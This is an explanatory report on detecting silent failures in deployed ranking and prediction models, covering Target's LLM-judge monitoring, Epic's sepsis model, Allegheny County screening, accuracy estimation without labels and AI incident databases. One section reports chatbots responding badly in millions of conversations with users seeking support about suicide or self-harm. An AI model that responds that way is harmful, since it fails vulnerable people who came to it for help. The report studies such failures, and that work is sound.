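Target then developed new bundle algorithms and compared them with the old ones on 99 products. The share of recommendations that raised an alert fell from 41.6 to 9.8 percent. This was an offline test with the same language model as judge, and the team has not yet measured the effect on sales. The new algorithms also recommend fewer products, 348 compared with 995. Recommendations that raised an alert fell from about 414 to 34, but those that didn't also fell, from about 581 to 314. Showing fewer acceptable products in order to remove most of the bad ones is probably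 worthwhile for a bundle, but the alert rate alone doesn't show this tradeoff.

### When the judge changes

MOSS also keeps a history of its scores and runs two checks for drift, separately for each kind of recommendation:

| Check | Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Current run with the past 7 days | Mean score down 1.5, or alert rate up 15 points | Down 2.5, or up 25 points |
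| Gradual | Past 7 days with the past 30 days | Mean score down 1.0, or alert rate up 10 points | Down 2.0, or up 20 points |

The team chose these limits by judgement and has not measured how quickly they detect a fault. The gradual check is not very sensitive to slow decay. If the mean score falls steadily, the gap between the 7-day and 30-day averages is only about 11.5 times the daily fall, so the score would have to fall by 0.087 a day, or 2.6 points a month, to produce a gap of 1.0. A fall of two points over six months, about as slow as the decay behind Google Play's stale table, would produce a gap of 0.13 and no warning. Comparing each week with a fixed period, such as the first month after launch, would catch it.

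A worse weakness is that Target reaches the language model that acts as judge through a service, which may change the model without notice. If a new model gives higher scores, the results improve while the recommendations stay the same. If the recommendations get worse at the same time, the two changes can cancel out. The check does flag a sudden rise of 2 points as suspicious, since real quality seldom improves that fast.

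Small changes around a judge can matter a good deal. Given the instructions written for o3, GPT-5's AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.528, almost chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.856 to 0.668. Replacing o3 with a newer, more capable model could therefore make the monitoring worse until someone retests it.

Nesen and colleagues check the judge with a fixed set of reference cases, which are stored recommendations that the software periodically rescores. Because the products and titles are the same each time, a clear shift in these scores must come from the judge. If the live scores shift but the reference scores don't, that suggests the cause is the site.

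### Would doctors notice a poor ranking?

Hospital staff may not notice a model's mistakes even though they see the patients it ranks, and the Epic Sepsis Model shows why. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's chosen limit triggers an alert.

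*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, while independent studies give a pooled value of 0.65. The Michigan stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021), so the result was published about 20 months after the last of them.

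Part of the gap came from the label. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Epic had used data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but more data doesn't correct a poor label. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score could simply reflect that suspicion.

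Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. That may be good advice for a ward, but it would not change the reported AUC, which does not depend on any threshold.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The old version kept running in the background to allow a comparison on the same patients. The new version was better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one.

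These results also suggest why staff had trouble noticing a poor model. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 7 to 14 percent of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis, compared with 13 to 26 percent for the new version. Most alerts from both versions were false because sepsis is uncommon. A nurse who finds that nine in ten alerts are false cannot tell whether the model is poor or the illness is rare without a count of all sepsis cases, including those the model missed.

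The old version's range also shows that one hospital's result may not hold for another. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) found that the old version did not reach a meaningful sensitivity in two county emergency departments, and concluded that each hospital needs to run its own check. Yet according to Epic's figures, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

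The new version's results also depend on whether researchers evaluate it by visit or by prediction. The figures above count each visit once, and a single high score at any time before sepsis begins counts as a success. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 by visit, but only 0.62 when it evaluated every prediction separately. At one threshold, staff would get about 24 false alerts for each true one. The by-visit figure shows whether the model can tell which patients will get sepsis, but a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert needs the by-prediction figure.

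### Screeners who worked around wrong scores

People with better information than the model can sometimes make up for its mistakes. In Allegheny County, child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

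After launch, the county discovered that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff had seen up to December 2017 and found that most had been right or nearly right, but some had been far off.

Staff often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate regardless of the displayed score. They were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the top band, they investigated those cases about as often as cases with correct scores.

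The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that staff were right. But the results of the investigations suggest that they were. In the 11 to 15 band, over half of the investigated families with too low a score went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Staff hadn't simply ignored the tool either, since the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after its launch.

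De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the call and open the original records, which did not contain the false zeros. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so people hired later might rely on it more. Probation staff using OxRec were in a weaker position because the software prompted them for their judgement immediately after showing its result.

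The hotline staff corrected individual cases but do not seem to have discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed it if the screen had shown the inputs as well as the score, because an input of zero for a family with a long record would have looked odd. The staff's good judgement may even have helped to hide the problem, since fewer bad decisions would leave less harm for outcome monitoring to detect.

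Organisations could log staff overrides to help detect a failing model. Staff declined to investigate 34 percent of all cases labelled mandatory, and 43 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Nobody watching the log would have known which labels were mistaken, so they couldn't have seen the higher rate. Asking staff for a short reason whenever they override a score would help, especially if "the score doesn't match the records" were one of the choices.

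### Who owns an alert?

Several Google teams told Breck and colleagues that they didn't check their input data because a much larger team produced it and would notice any problem. Others didn't monitor their own model because its output went into a larger system, whose engineers they expected to notice any errors. But the larger team may not need a column that the smaller team depends on, and a small model's errors can be too small to stand out from the larger system's normal variation.

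In Naveed and colleagues' review, 30 sources report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, almost as many as the 31 that report difficulty locating the cause of a fault. Software usually detects a problem and sends the alert, but people investigate it. Each alert therefore needs a named person who understands the feature or model, has time to look, and can stop the model or return to an earlier version. Rao and colleagues list who should monitor as an open question. At the Dutch probation service, a warning about OxRec would have had no obvious recipient.

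Even someone clearly responsible for alerts will stop reading them if most are false, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose software tests 500 features every day, and each test gives a false alarm one time in a hundred. The owner would get five false alarms a day, or about 150 a month, and would have to find a single real fault among 151 alerts. Stricter tests, with one false alarm in a thousand, would reduce the 150 to 15 but would also miss smaller faults. When many features depend on one table, a fault in that table can set off dozens of alerts at once. Naveed and colleagues list merging such duplicates among the open problems.

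At Target, a typical MOSS run scored 1,773 recommendations and flagged 28 percent of them. Six such runs a day would produce about 3,000 flags, far more than a few reviewers could read one by one. MOSS exposed two defects, and in both cases the useful evidence was a pattern across alerts, such as a cluster in a few categories or a single bad source. Yet drift warnings go to the same channel as alerts about single products. A warning that the whole ranking has got worse would be safer in a separate channel, with one person responsible for answering it.

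## Can a fall in accuracy be detected before the outcomes are known?

A team can often detect a fall in accuracy early if it comes from a change in the mix of people or items. If the same kinds of people or items start to behave differently, the inputs and scores look the same as before, so the team generally has to wait for the outcomes.

### How long the wait is

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the outcome that shows whether it was right. Huyen's notes for Stanford CS 329S (2022), a course on designing machine-learning systems, give examples. People click on a recommended video within seconds. A company that sends customers clothes chosen by a model waits weeks for them to try the clothes on. Cardholders usually have one to three months to dispute a payment, so a bank cannot be sure until then which payments were fraudulent. According to *A critical review of existing and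 new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), a borrower usually counts as having defaulted after missing three payments in twelve months, so a bank needs a year to check its predictions. The probation service needs two years to check OxRec's predictions of two-year risk.

Even fast labels need a cut-off, because software can record "no click" only after waiting a set time for a click. Huyen cites a study by Twitter's advertising team, which found that most ad clicks came within five minutes but some came hours later. If a team waits five minutes and misses 10 percent of clicks, it measures a true click rate of 4 percent as 3.6 percent. If a redesign then makes people read longer before they click, and the team misses 20 percent, the measured rate drops to 3.2 percent even though the ranking is no worse.

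A team can shorten the wait by checking an earlier outcome, known as a proxy label, such as a missed first payment instead of a default. But borrowers who miss their first payment may differ from those who fall behind in the tenth month, so most teams also test whether the inputs and scores have changed.

### The population stability index

Banks often use the population stability index, which compares how a population is spread over a set of groups now with how it was spread when the bank built the model:

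PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of people in group j at the start, and pⱼ is the share now. The groups can be ranges of an input, such as income, or of the score. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one.

Suppose a magazine ranks its subscribers by their chance of renewing next year and sorts them into three bands:

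| Band | Share who renew | Share of subscribers at launch | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | 25% | −0.25 × ln(0.50) = 0.173 |
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 90% | 20% | 45% | 0.25 × ln(2.25) = 0.203 |

The PSI is 0.376, well into the range for a substantial change. But if the magazine predicts that only the high band will renew, its predictions are correct for 90, 60 and 90 percent of subscribers in the three bands, and its overall accuracy is 81 percent both at launch and now. The AUC rises slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. This is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

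Suppose instead the mix stays the same, but the magazine drops the crossword that its most loyal readers subscribed for, and only 10 percent of the high band renew. Every subscriber has the same inputs and the same score as before, so the PSI is zero. Yet accuracy falls from 81 to 65 percent and the AUC from 0.84 to 0.59. The magazine will find out when the renewals fail to arrive. This is a concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

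The index also can't show why a distribution has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's record for its marketing, everyone gains an enquiry. Many people then get worse scores although they are no more likely to default, and the index can't distinguish this from an influx of riskier applicants. Monitoring only the average score is even less informative, because a shift in one input can cancel out a shift in another.

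Conventional significance tests have the opposite problem, since in large populations they can flag differences that hardly any bank would care about. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15 percent, while the PSI is only 0.0001.

Drift tests are still worth running because they take little compute, and a sudden jump in one input often means a broken table. MOSS's drift checks at Target avoid part of the problem because they track a judge's assessment of the recommendations themselves.

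### Estimating accuracy from the scores alone

If a model's scores are calibrated, they already contain an estimate of how often it is right. Take five subscribers, and suppose the magazine predicts a renewal for everyone with a score above 0.5:

| Score | Prediction | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Renews | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | Renews | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | Renews | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | Does not renew | 0.70 |
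| 0.10 | Does not renew | 0.90 |

The last column adds up to 3.95, so the expected accuracy is 3.95/5, or 79 percent, before anyone has renewed or cancelled.

The same reasoning applies to ranking measures. The expected precision in the top two places is (0.95 + 0.80)/2, or 0.875. For AUC, the chance that a pair of subscribers is in the right order is the upper one's chance of renewing times the lower one's chance of not renewing. This is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 for the top pair, and the sum over all ten pairs is 4.92. The chances of the wrong order, where the lower subscriber renews and the upper one does not, add up to 0.52. The estimated AUC is 4.92/(4.92 + 0.52), or about 0.90. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) extends methods of this kind from accuracy to AUC, precision and sensitivity, after calibrating the scores separately for each class.

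The estimate of accuracy depends on calibration. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) proves that the error in the estimated accuracy is at most the average calibration error. A covariate shift can spoil calibration even when nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose that half of the subscribers with a score of 0.60 live in cities and renew 80 percent of the time, and the other half live in the country and renew 40 percent of the time. Together they renew 60 percent of the time, so the score is calibrated. If three-quarters of the subscribers with that score next year live in the country, only 50 percent will renew, and the score will be too high.

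Białek and colleagues correct for this with Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). It weights each old, labelled record by the share of records that have its inputs now, divided by the share that had them then. Country subscribers get a weight of 0.75/0.50 = 1.5, and city subscribers get 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. Recalibrating the score with these weights gives (0.5 × 0.80 + 1.5 × 0.40)/2 = 0.50, the correct figure. Counting shares isn't feasible with dozens of inputs, so PAPE trains a second model to distinguish old records from new ones and converts its probabilities into weights.

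The researchers tested PAPE on US census data. They trained models on records from 2015 to predict things like income and employment, used 2016 as the labelled reference period, and then estimated performance on batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018 without using the labels. This gave 959 combinations of model and dataset and 36,675 batches. They measured the average error in standard errors, the amount by which a batch's result typically varies by chance:

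| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 |
| Calibrated scores without weights | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Recompute the 2016 result with weighted records | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An error of about 0.8 is unavoidable, because accuracy on a single batch varies by chance even when the model's true accuracy is known. PAPE therefore comes close to the best possible result. But most of the improvement comes from using calibrated scores, and the weights add little. Several of the researchers work for NannyML, which develops monitoring software. The test was also fairly easy, because it used census records from neighbouring years.

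PAPE has two limits that more data cannot remove. First, it cannot reliably estimate accuracy for people unlike anyone in the labelled records. If the magazine starts selling abroad, it has no foreign subscribers from earlier years to give more weight to. Second, PAPE works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If the true chances of renewal for the top two of the five subscribers fell to 0.40 and 0.30, the expected accuracy would be 58 percent, but the estimate would still be 79 percent because the scores would not change. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) reports that estimates from calibrated scores became less accurate under concept shift in preliminary tests on real data.

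Many pipeline faults have the same effect as a concept shift. If a fault turns a third of a shop's ratings into zeros, a recorded zero no longer means what it did in the training data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most research on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about the source of a change, and it examines cases where the population changes and the data also become faulty. Such combined cases are probably common, because a team that sees a drop in accuracy seldom knows its cause in advance.

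### Why inputs alone cannot settle the question

A better algorithm will not make it possible to determine a model's accuracy from unlabelled data alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that without further assumptions, a team can determine accuracy on new data only if it can work out the new relation between inputs and outcomes. Unlabelled data show which inputs have become more common, but not how those inputs now relate to outcomes.

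Suppose a clinic's model puts every patient with a fever in the "flu" group. Last winter, 50 of every 100 patients had flu, and 45 of those had a fever. Of the 50 without flu, 15 had a fever. The model was right for 45 + 35 = 80 patients. This winter, 78 of every 100 patients have a fever, and there are no test results yet. Two explanations fit:

- More patients have flu, and flu causes fever as often as before. Then 80 of every 100 have flu, 72 of them with a fever, and the model is right for 72 + 14 = 86.
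- A patient with a fever is as likely to have flu as before (75 percent), and so is one without (12.5 percent). Then the model is right for about 58.5 + 19.3, or 78.

So accuracy has either risen by 6 points or fallen by 2, and the patients' temperatures are identical in both cases. Only the second explanation is a covariate shift. The first is a label shift, in which the outcomes become more or less common but each outcome still goes with the same inputs. A clinic that knows a flu epidemic has started can reasonably choose the first explanation, but that knowledge comes from outside the model's data.

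Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model was 80 percent accurate, 80 percent of old cases lie above the threshold. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimate of the model's accuracy on them. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the census test by Białek and colleagues, the method did hardly better than assuming no change, with an error in estimated accuracy of 1.58 compared with 1.62. Good results on one kind of shift are therefore poor evidence that a method will work on another.

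### When equally good models disagree

Another approach is to look for inputs for which the training data do not clearly determine the prediction. Many different models can fit the same past records about equally well. Their predictions mostly agree on familiar inputs and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, so a rise in disagreement suggests that the deployed model is receiving inputs unlike those in its training data.

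Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this into a test called D3M. They train a model whose last layer has a range of plausible settings instead of a single one, so they can draw many variants without retraining. For each batch of held-out old data, they record the highest rate at which any variant's predictions differ from the main model's. They then compute the same rate for each batch of new, unlabelled cases. The test raises an alarm if the new rate exceeds, say, 90 percent of the recorded rates. This threshold limits false alarms to about one batch in ten when nothing has changed.

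They tested D3M on three public datasets where accuracy is known to fall. The table gives the share of runs in which it raised an alarm:

| Data | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Detecting a problem from 50 slides without a single diagnosis is impressive, but the results for heart disease are much weaker. Increasing the number of cases from 10 to 20 lowered the detection rate, and at 50 cases the rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten repetitions. A simpler test that checks only for a change in inputs reached 98 percent there. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than competing methods on small batches.

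The researchers also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. When they trained the model on patients from before 2018 and tested it on later half-years, accuracy barely fell and D3M raised few alarms. A test that raises an alarm at any change in inputs would have disturbed staff unnecessarily. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, accuracy fell, and D3M and all the other methods detected it. D3M's main benefit in a hospital would therefore be fewer false alarms. The experiments used past records, so they don't show how staff would have responded.

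Disagreement between the variants cannot reveal the magazine's lost crossword readers. Those readers' inputs have not changed, so each variant gives the same answers as before, and all of the variants are wrong.

### Checking every day without crying wolf

A team that tests for a problem every day will eventually get a false alarm. If each daily test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the results are independent, the chance of at least one in two weeks is 51 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the team looks.

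Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe such a test for teams that can get a few true labels. A second model guesses the labels of all the other cases, and the true labels show how far off those guesses are:

estimated error = error according to the guesses + (true error − error according to the guesses, where both are known)

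Suppose a second model's guesses suggest that the deployed model is wrong in 8 percent of 1,500 unlabelled cases. In 100 cases with true labels, the deployed model is wrong in 14 percent, but the guesses suggested 9 percent. Adding the difference gives an estimate of 8 + (14 − 9) = 13 percent. This estimate is correct on average even if the second model is bad, because the true labels remove its bias. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy. The software raises an alarm when there is high confidence that the average error since monitoring began exceeds the original error by more than a preset tolerance.

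In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs, with one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones arriving at each step. The average error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. A test that combined both kinds of image raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A test that used no true labels raised no alarm in the period studied. In a second experiment, a language model was given questions that became too hard for it, and its error passed the limit at step 280. The combined test raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test that used only labels did so at about step 530. When GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses instead of a small model, the alarm came at step 450 rather than step 509.

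The guesses save some time, but detection depends on the few true labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that tests without any true labels rest on assumptions about calibration that are hard to verify. *Sequential harmful shift detection without labels* describes one such test. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), its method trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors and monitors those estimates.

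The combined test reacts slowly to late faults because it averages over the whole period. Suppose a model is wrong 10 percent of the time, the tolerance is 5 points, and a defect raises the error to 30 percent. If the defect appears after 100 steps, the average error passes 15 percent 34 steps later. If it appears after 1,000 steps, the average takes 334 steps to pass 15 percent, and the alarm comes later still. A team could restart the average every few months, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

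The combined test helps when true labels are expensive, but it does not remove the delay in getting them. Someone can be paid to label a photograph today, but nobody can know today who will reoffend in the next two years. For OxRec, the true labels in the formula would therefore come from people scored two years earlier.

Census files, replayed hospital records and altered photographs are all stand-ins for a live system. Naveed and colleagues found that using such stand-ins is typical of the field.

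### Outcomes that a ranking hides

For ranking models, the outcomes can stay incomplete however long a team waits, because the ranking influences which outcomes anyone observes. This is called exposure bias. Stanford CS 329S gives the example of two songs that a model scores almost equally. The one placed slightly higher gets more clicks, the next version of the model is trained on those clicks, and the gap widens. If a fault pushes good songs down the list, they get few clicks and then seem unpopular in the records.

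One remedy is random exploration, in which the organisation deliberately gives some low-ranked items or people a chance and records how likely each was to get it. It can then correct for the unequal chances with inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each observed outcome by the probability of observing it:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

The sum runs over the observed cases. The outcome yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that the organisation would observe case i.

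Suppose an employer has 100 applicants and interviews the 20 that the model ranked highest, plus 8 of the other 80 chosen at random. It finds 12 suitable people among the top 20 and 2 among the 8. Of the 14 suitable people interviewed, 12, or 86 percent, were in the top 20. But each person in the lower group had only a 1 in 10 chance of an interview, so each suitable person found there stands for ten. The estimated total is 12 + 2 × 10 = 32 suitable applicants, and the model ranked only about 38 percent of them in the top 20.

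The estimate is unbiased but very noisy. If one of the 8 people were suitable, the total would be 22 and the model's share 55 percent, while if three were suitable, the total would be 42 and the share 29 percent. Small probabilities increase the noise, since a person with a 1 in 100 chance of an interview would count as a hundred people. If some people have no chance of an interview, weighting cannot account for them.

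In a feed or a search engine, the relevant probability is the chance that a user looks at the item. If every user looks at the first result and one in five looks at the fifth, a click rate of 4 percent in fifth place means that 4/0.2 = 20 percent of the users who saw that result clicked on it. A first-place result with a 10 percent click rate is therefore only half as attractive as the one in fifth place. Teams can estimate how often people look at each position by swapping results at random, as Radlinski and Joachims did.

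When cases were not chosen at random, analysts also have to estimate each case's probability of being selected. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) considers an example in which patients in rich areas keep more medical appointments and are therefore more likely to have a recorded diagnosis. Weighting can correct for this if the model of who attends is right, an assumption that random selection avoids.

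Exploration loses clicks because it shows users worse items. Suppose the shop with 10 million recommendations a day and a click rate of 4 percent fills 1 percent of the places with random products, which users click 1 percent of the time. Those 100,000 places bring 1,000 clicks instead of 4,000, so the shop loses 0.75 percent of its clicks. Swapping neighbouring results loses far fewer clicks, but the shop learns nothing from it about products at the bottom of the list.

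Random checks can do far more harm when the cases are people. When Rotterdam investigated welfare recipients at random, most of them had broken no rule. And no court could release defendants by lottery to find out whether a risk model was right about them. Where random checks are unacceptable, analysts can only calculate a range for the model's accuracy. Suppose an employer interviews the 30 applicants out of 100 that a model ranked highest, and finds 18 suitable. If nothing is known about the other 70, the model may have found anywhere from 18 out of 88 suitable people (20 percent) to all of them. If the employer assumes that at most 30 percent of the others are suitable, the lower end rises to 18 out of 39, or 46 percent. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops estimates of such ranges, whose width depends on how much the unobserved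 cases might differ from the observed ones.

### A fault with no "before"

Drift tests, disagreement tests and sequential tests all compare the present with an earlier period, so they miss a fault that was there from the first day. If the Dutch probation service had computed a PSI every month from 2018, with OxRec's first months as the baseline, the swapped formulas would have affected the baseline and the later months equally. The index would have stayed near zero as long as the caseload stayed the same.

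Estimating accuracy from the scores would have been no better, because the calculation would have treated the wrong percentages as calibrated. PAPE could have corrected the percentages by recalibrating on labelled cases from the installed software, but the service would have had to wait two years and look up who had reoffended, and by then it could have measured the errors directly.

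## What do incident databases record, and what do they leave out?

Incident databases record AI failures that somebody noticed, connected to a harm and made public, usually through the press. They leave out most failures that stay inside an organisation and all failures that nobody has noticed. They are still the main public record of how AI goes wrong, so their rules for what to include affect which failures researchers and governments study.

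### Three databases and what they accept

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database (AIID) a news article, court filing or other public source. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

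McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call their definition of an incident "eventy", because something has to happen before the database can record an incident. Two years after the public launch, a backlog of submissions that did not meet this definition had built up. A risk that has not yet led to a known harm goes into a separate category, called issues.

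The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository works in a similar way. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), anyone can submit a case, and the repository reviews submissions before publishing them. It accepts controversies about AI as well as incidents, so a public dispute about a system could qualify even if nobody had shown any harm. Raji and colleagues drew their 283 failures from this repository.

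*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) fills this database automatically from news articles. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and tags them with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition. About 1,000 events a day have an AI tag. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to any incident, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which led to harm; hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm; and unrelated events. The OECD puts the number of resulting entries at about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

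For a dataset published in March 2026, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) took entries from all three:

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public documents, mostly news, that anyone can submit | Public documents that anyone can submit | Automated news feed |
| Who decides | Editors | Reviewers | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Incidents and controversies | Actual harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) |
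| Entries in the dataset | 1,200 | 1,478 | 7,027 |

The AIID had reached 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), so its total in late 2026 is probably higher. The OECD's much larger number is partly due to repeated entries. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

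### Where a silent failure drops out

Suppose a housing association uses software to rank applicants for flats by need, and an update makes the software ignore medical conditions. People with serious illnesses move down the list and wait longer.

An incident can be recorded only after somebody notices it. An applicant for a flat who should be ranked 40th but is now ranked 90th knows only that the wait is long, which is usual for flats. By contrast, a man the police arrest because of a false face match knows immediately that something has gone wrong.

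Whoever notices the fault then has to tell outsiders. If an engineer finds it after two years, the association may repair it without reporting it. Companies rarely volunteer such information. The AIID began recording official responses from developers and users of AI systems to add detail to press reports, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 of its incidents, found very few such responses.

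Next, a reporter has to describe the fault in terms that will get the article into a database. If a local paper calls it "a computer error in the waiting list", the news service may not attach an AI tag, and then the article will never reach the OECD's language models.

Finally, the case has to meet the database's definition. The AIID's editors would probably reject a report that the ranking had become less accurate, because Atherton and McGregor tell them to normally exclude degraded performance unless there is evidence that it meaningfully affected someone. A report that 300 sick people waited an extra year would qualify. Atherton and McGregor also treat statistical findings without identifiable events as issues. By that rule, the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model would be an issue unless somebody connected a missed alert to a patient.

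Until November 2024, the OECD monitor's definition of an incident covered "deviations from expected performance" that might compromise a system's safety, fairness or trustworthiness, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. That definition could have admitted a ranking that had merely got worse, though only if a newspaper had written about it. The current definition suits silent failures less well because it requires harm or a plausible route to it. The model that sorted the news under the old definition had a recall of 90 percent, measured on a labelled set of news sentences rather than on all incidents in the world.

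Near misses could reveal faults before anyone gets hurt, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. It is also unclear what would qualify. The AIID counts an event as a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. In Allegheny County, hotline staff often made the right decision despite a wrong score. An editor could call these cases near misses, or could regard the staff as part of the system, in which case they would not qualify.

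### What the counts miss

Recent studies find that the databases favour sudden, dramatic events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children from all three databases and warns that harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A faulty ranking at a small Dutch agency is therefore less likely to get an entry than one at Google.

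Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects. People report more incidents when AI gets more public attention, but each failure may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger.

It is hard to measure how much the databases miss, because few harms have an independent count. Mengesha and colleagues made a rough estimate for the chatbot conversations described above. They combined usage figures with statistics that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, and assumed that other chatbots behaved similarly:

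| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |

The number of entries rose almost tenfold while the share of bad responses fell by nearly half. A count of incidents is therefore a poor measure of whether a system is improving, because the count depends on how many people use the system and how much the press writes about it, as well as on how often it fails.

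### Two ranking failures as database entries

The OECD monitor's entry on the Dutch probation service's risk tool is titled *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm*. The full title also calls the tool's risk assessments "discriminatory and inaccurate", and the summary, written by a language model, mentions errors in formulas. But the entry is tagged with only two of the OECD's principles, fairness and respect for human rights. The monitor's earlier documentation also lists robustness, safety and accountability, any of which would suit a swapped formula. Someone who searched by those three tags for models that calculate the wrong number would miss this entry.

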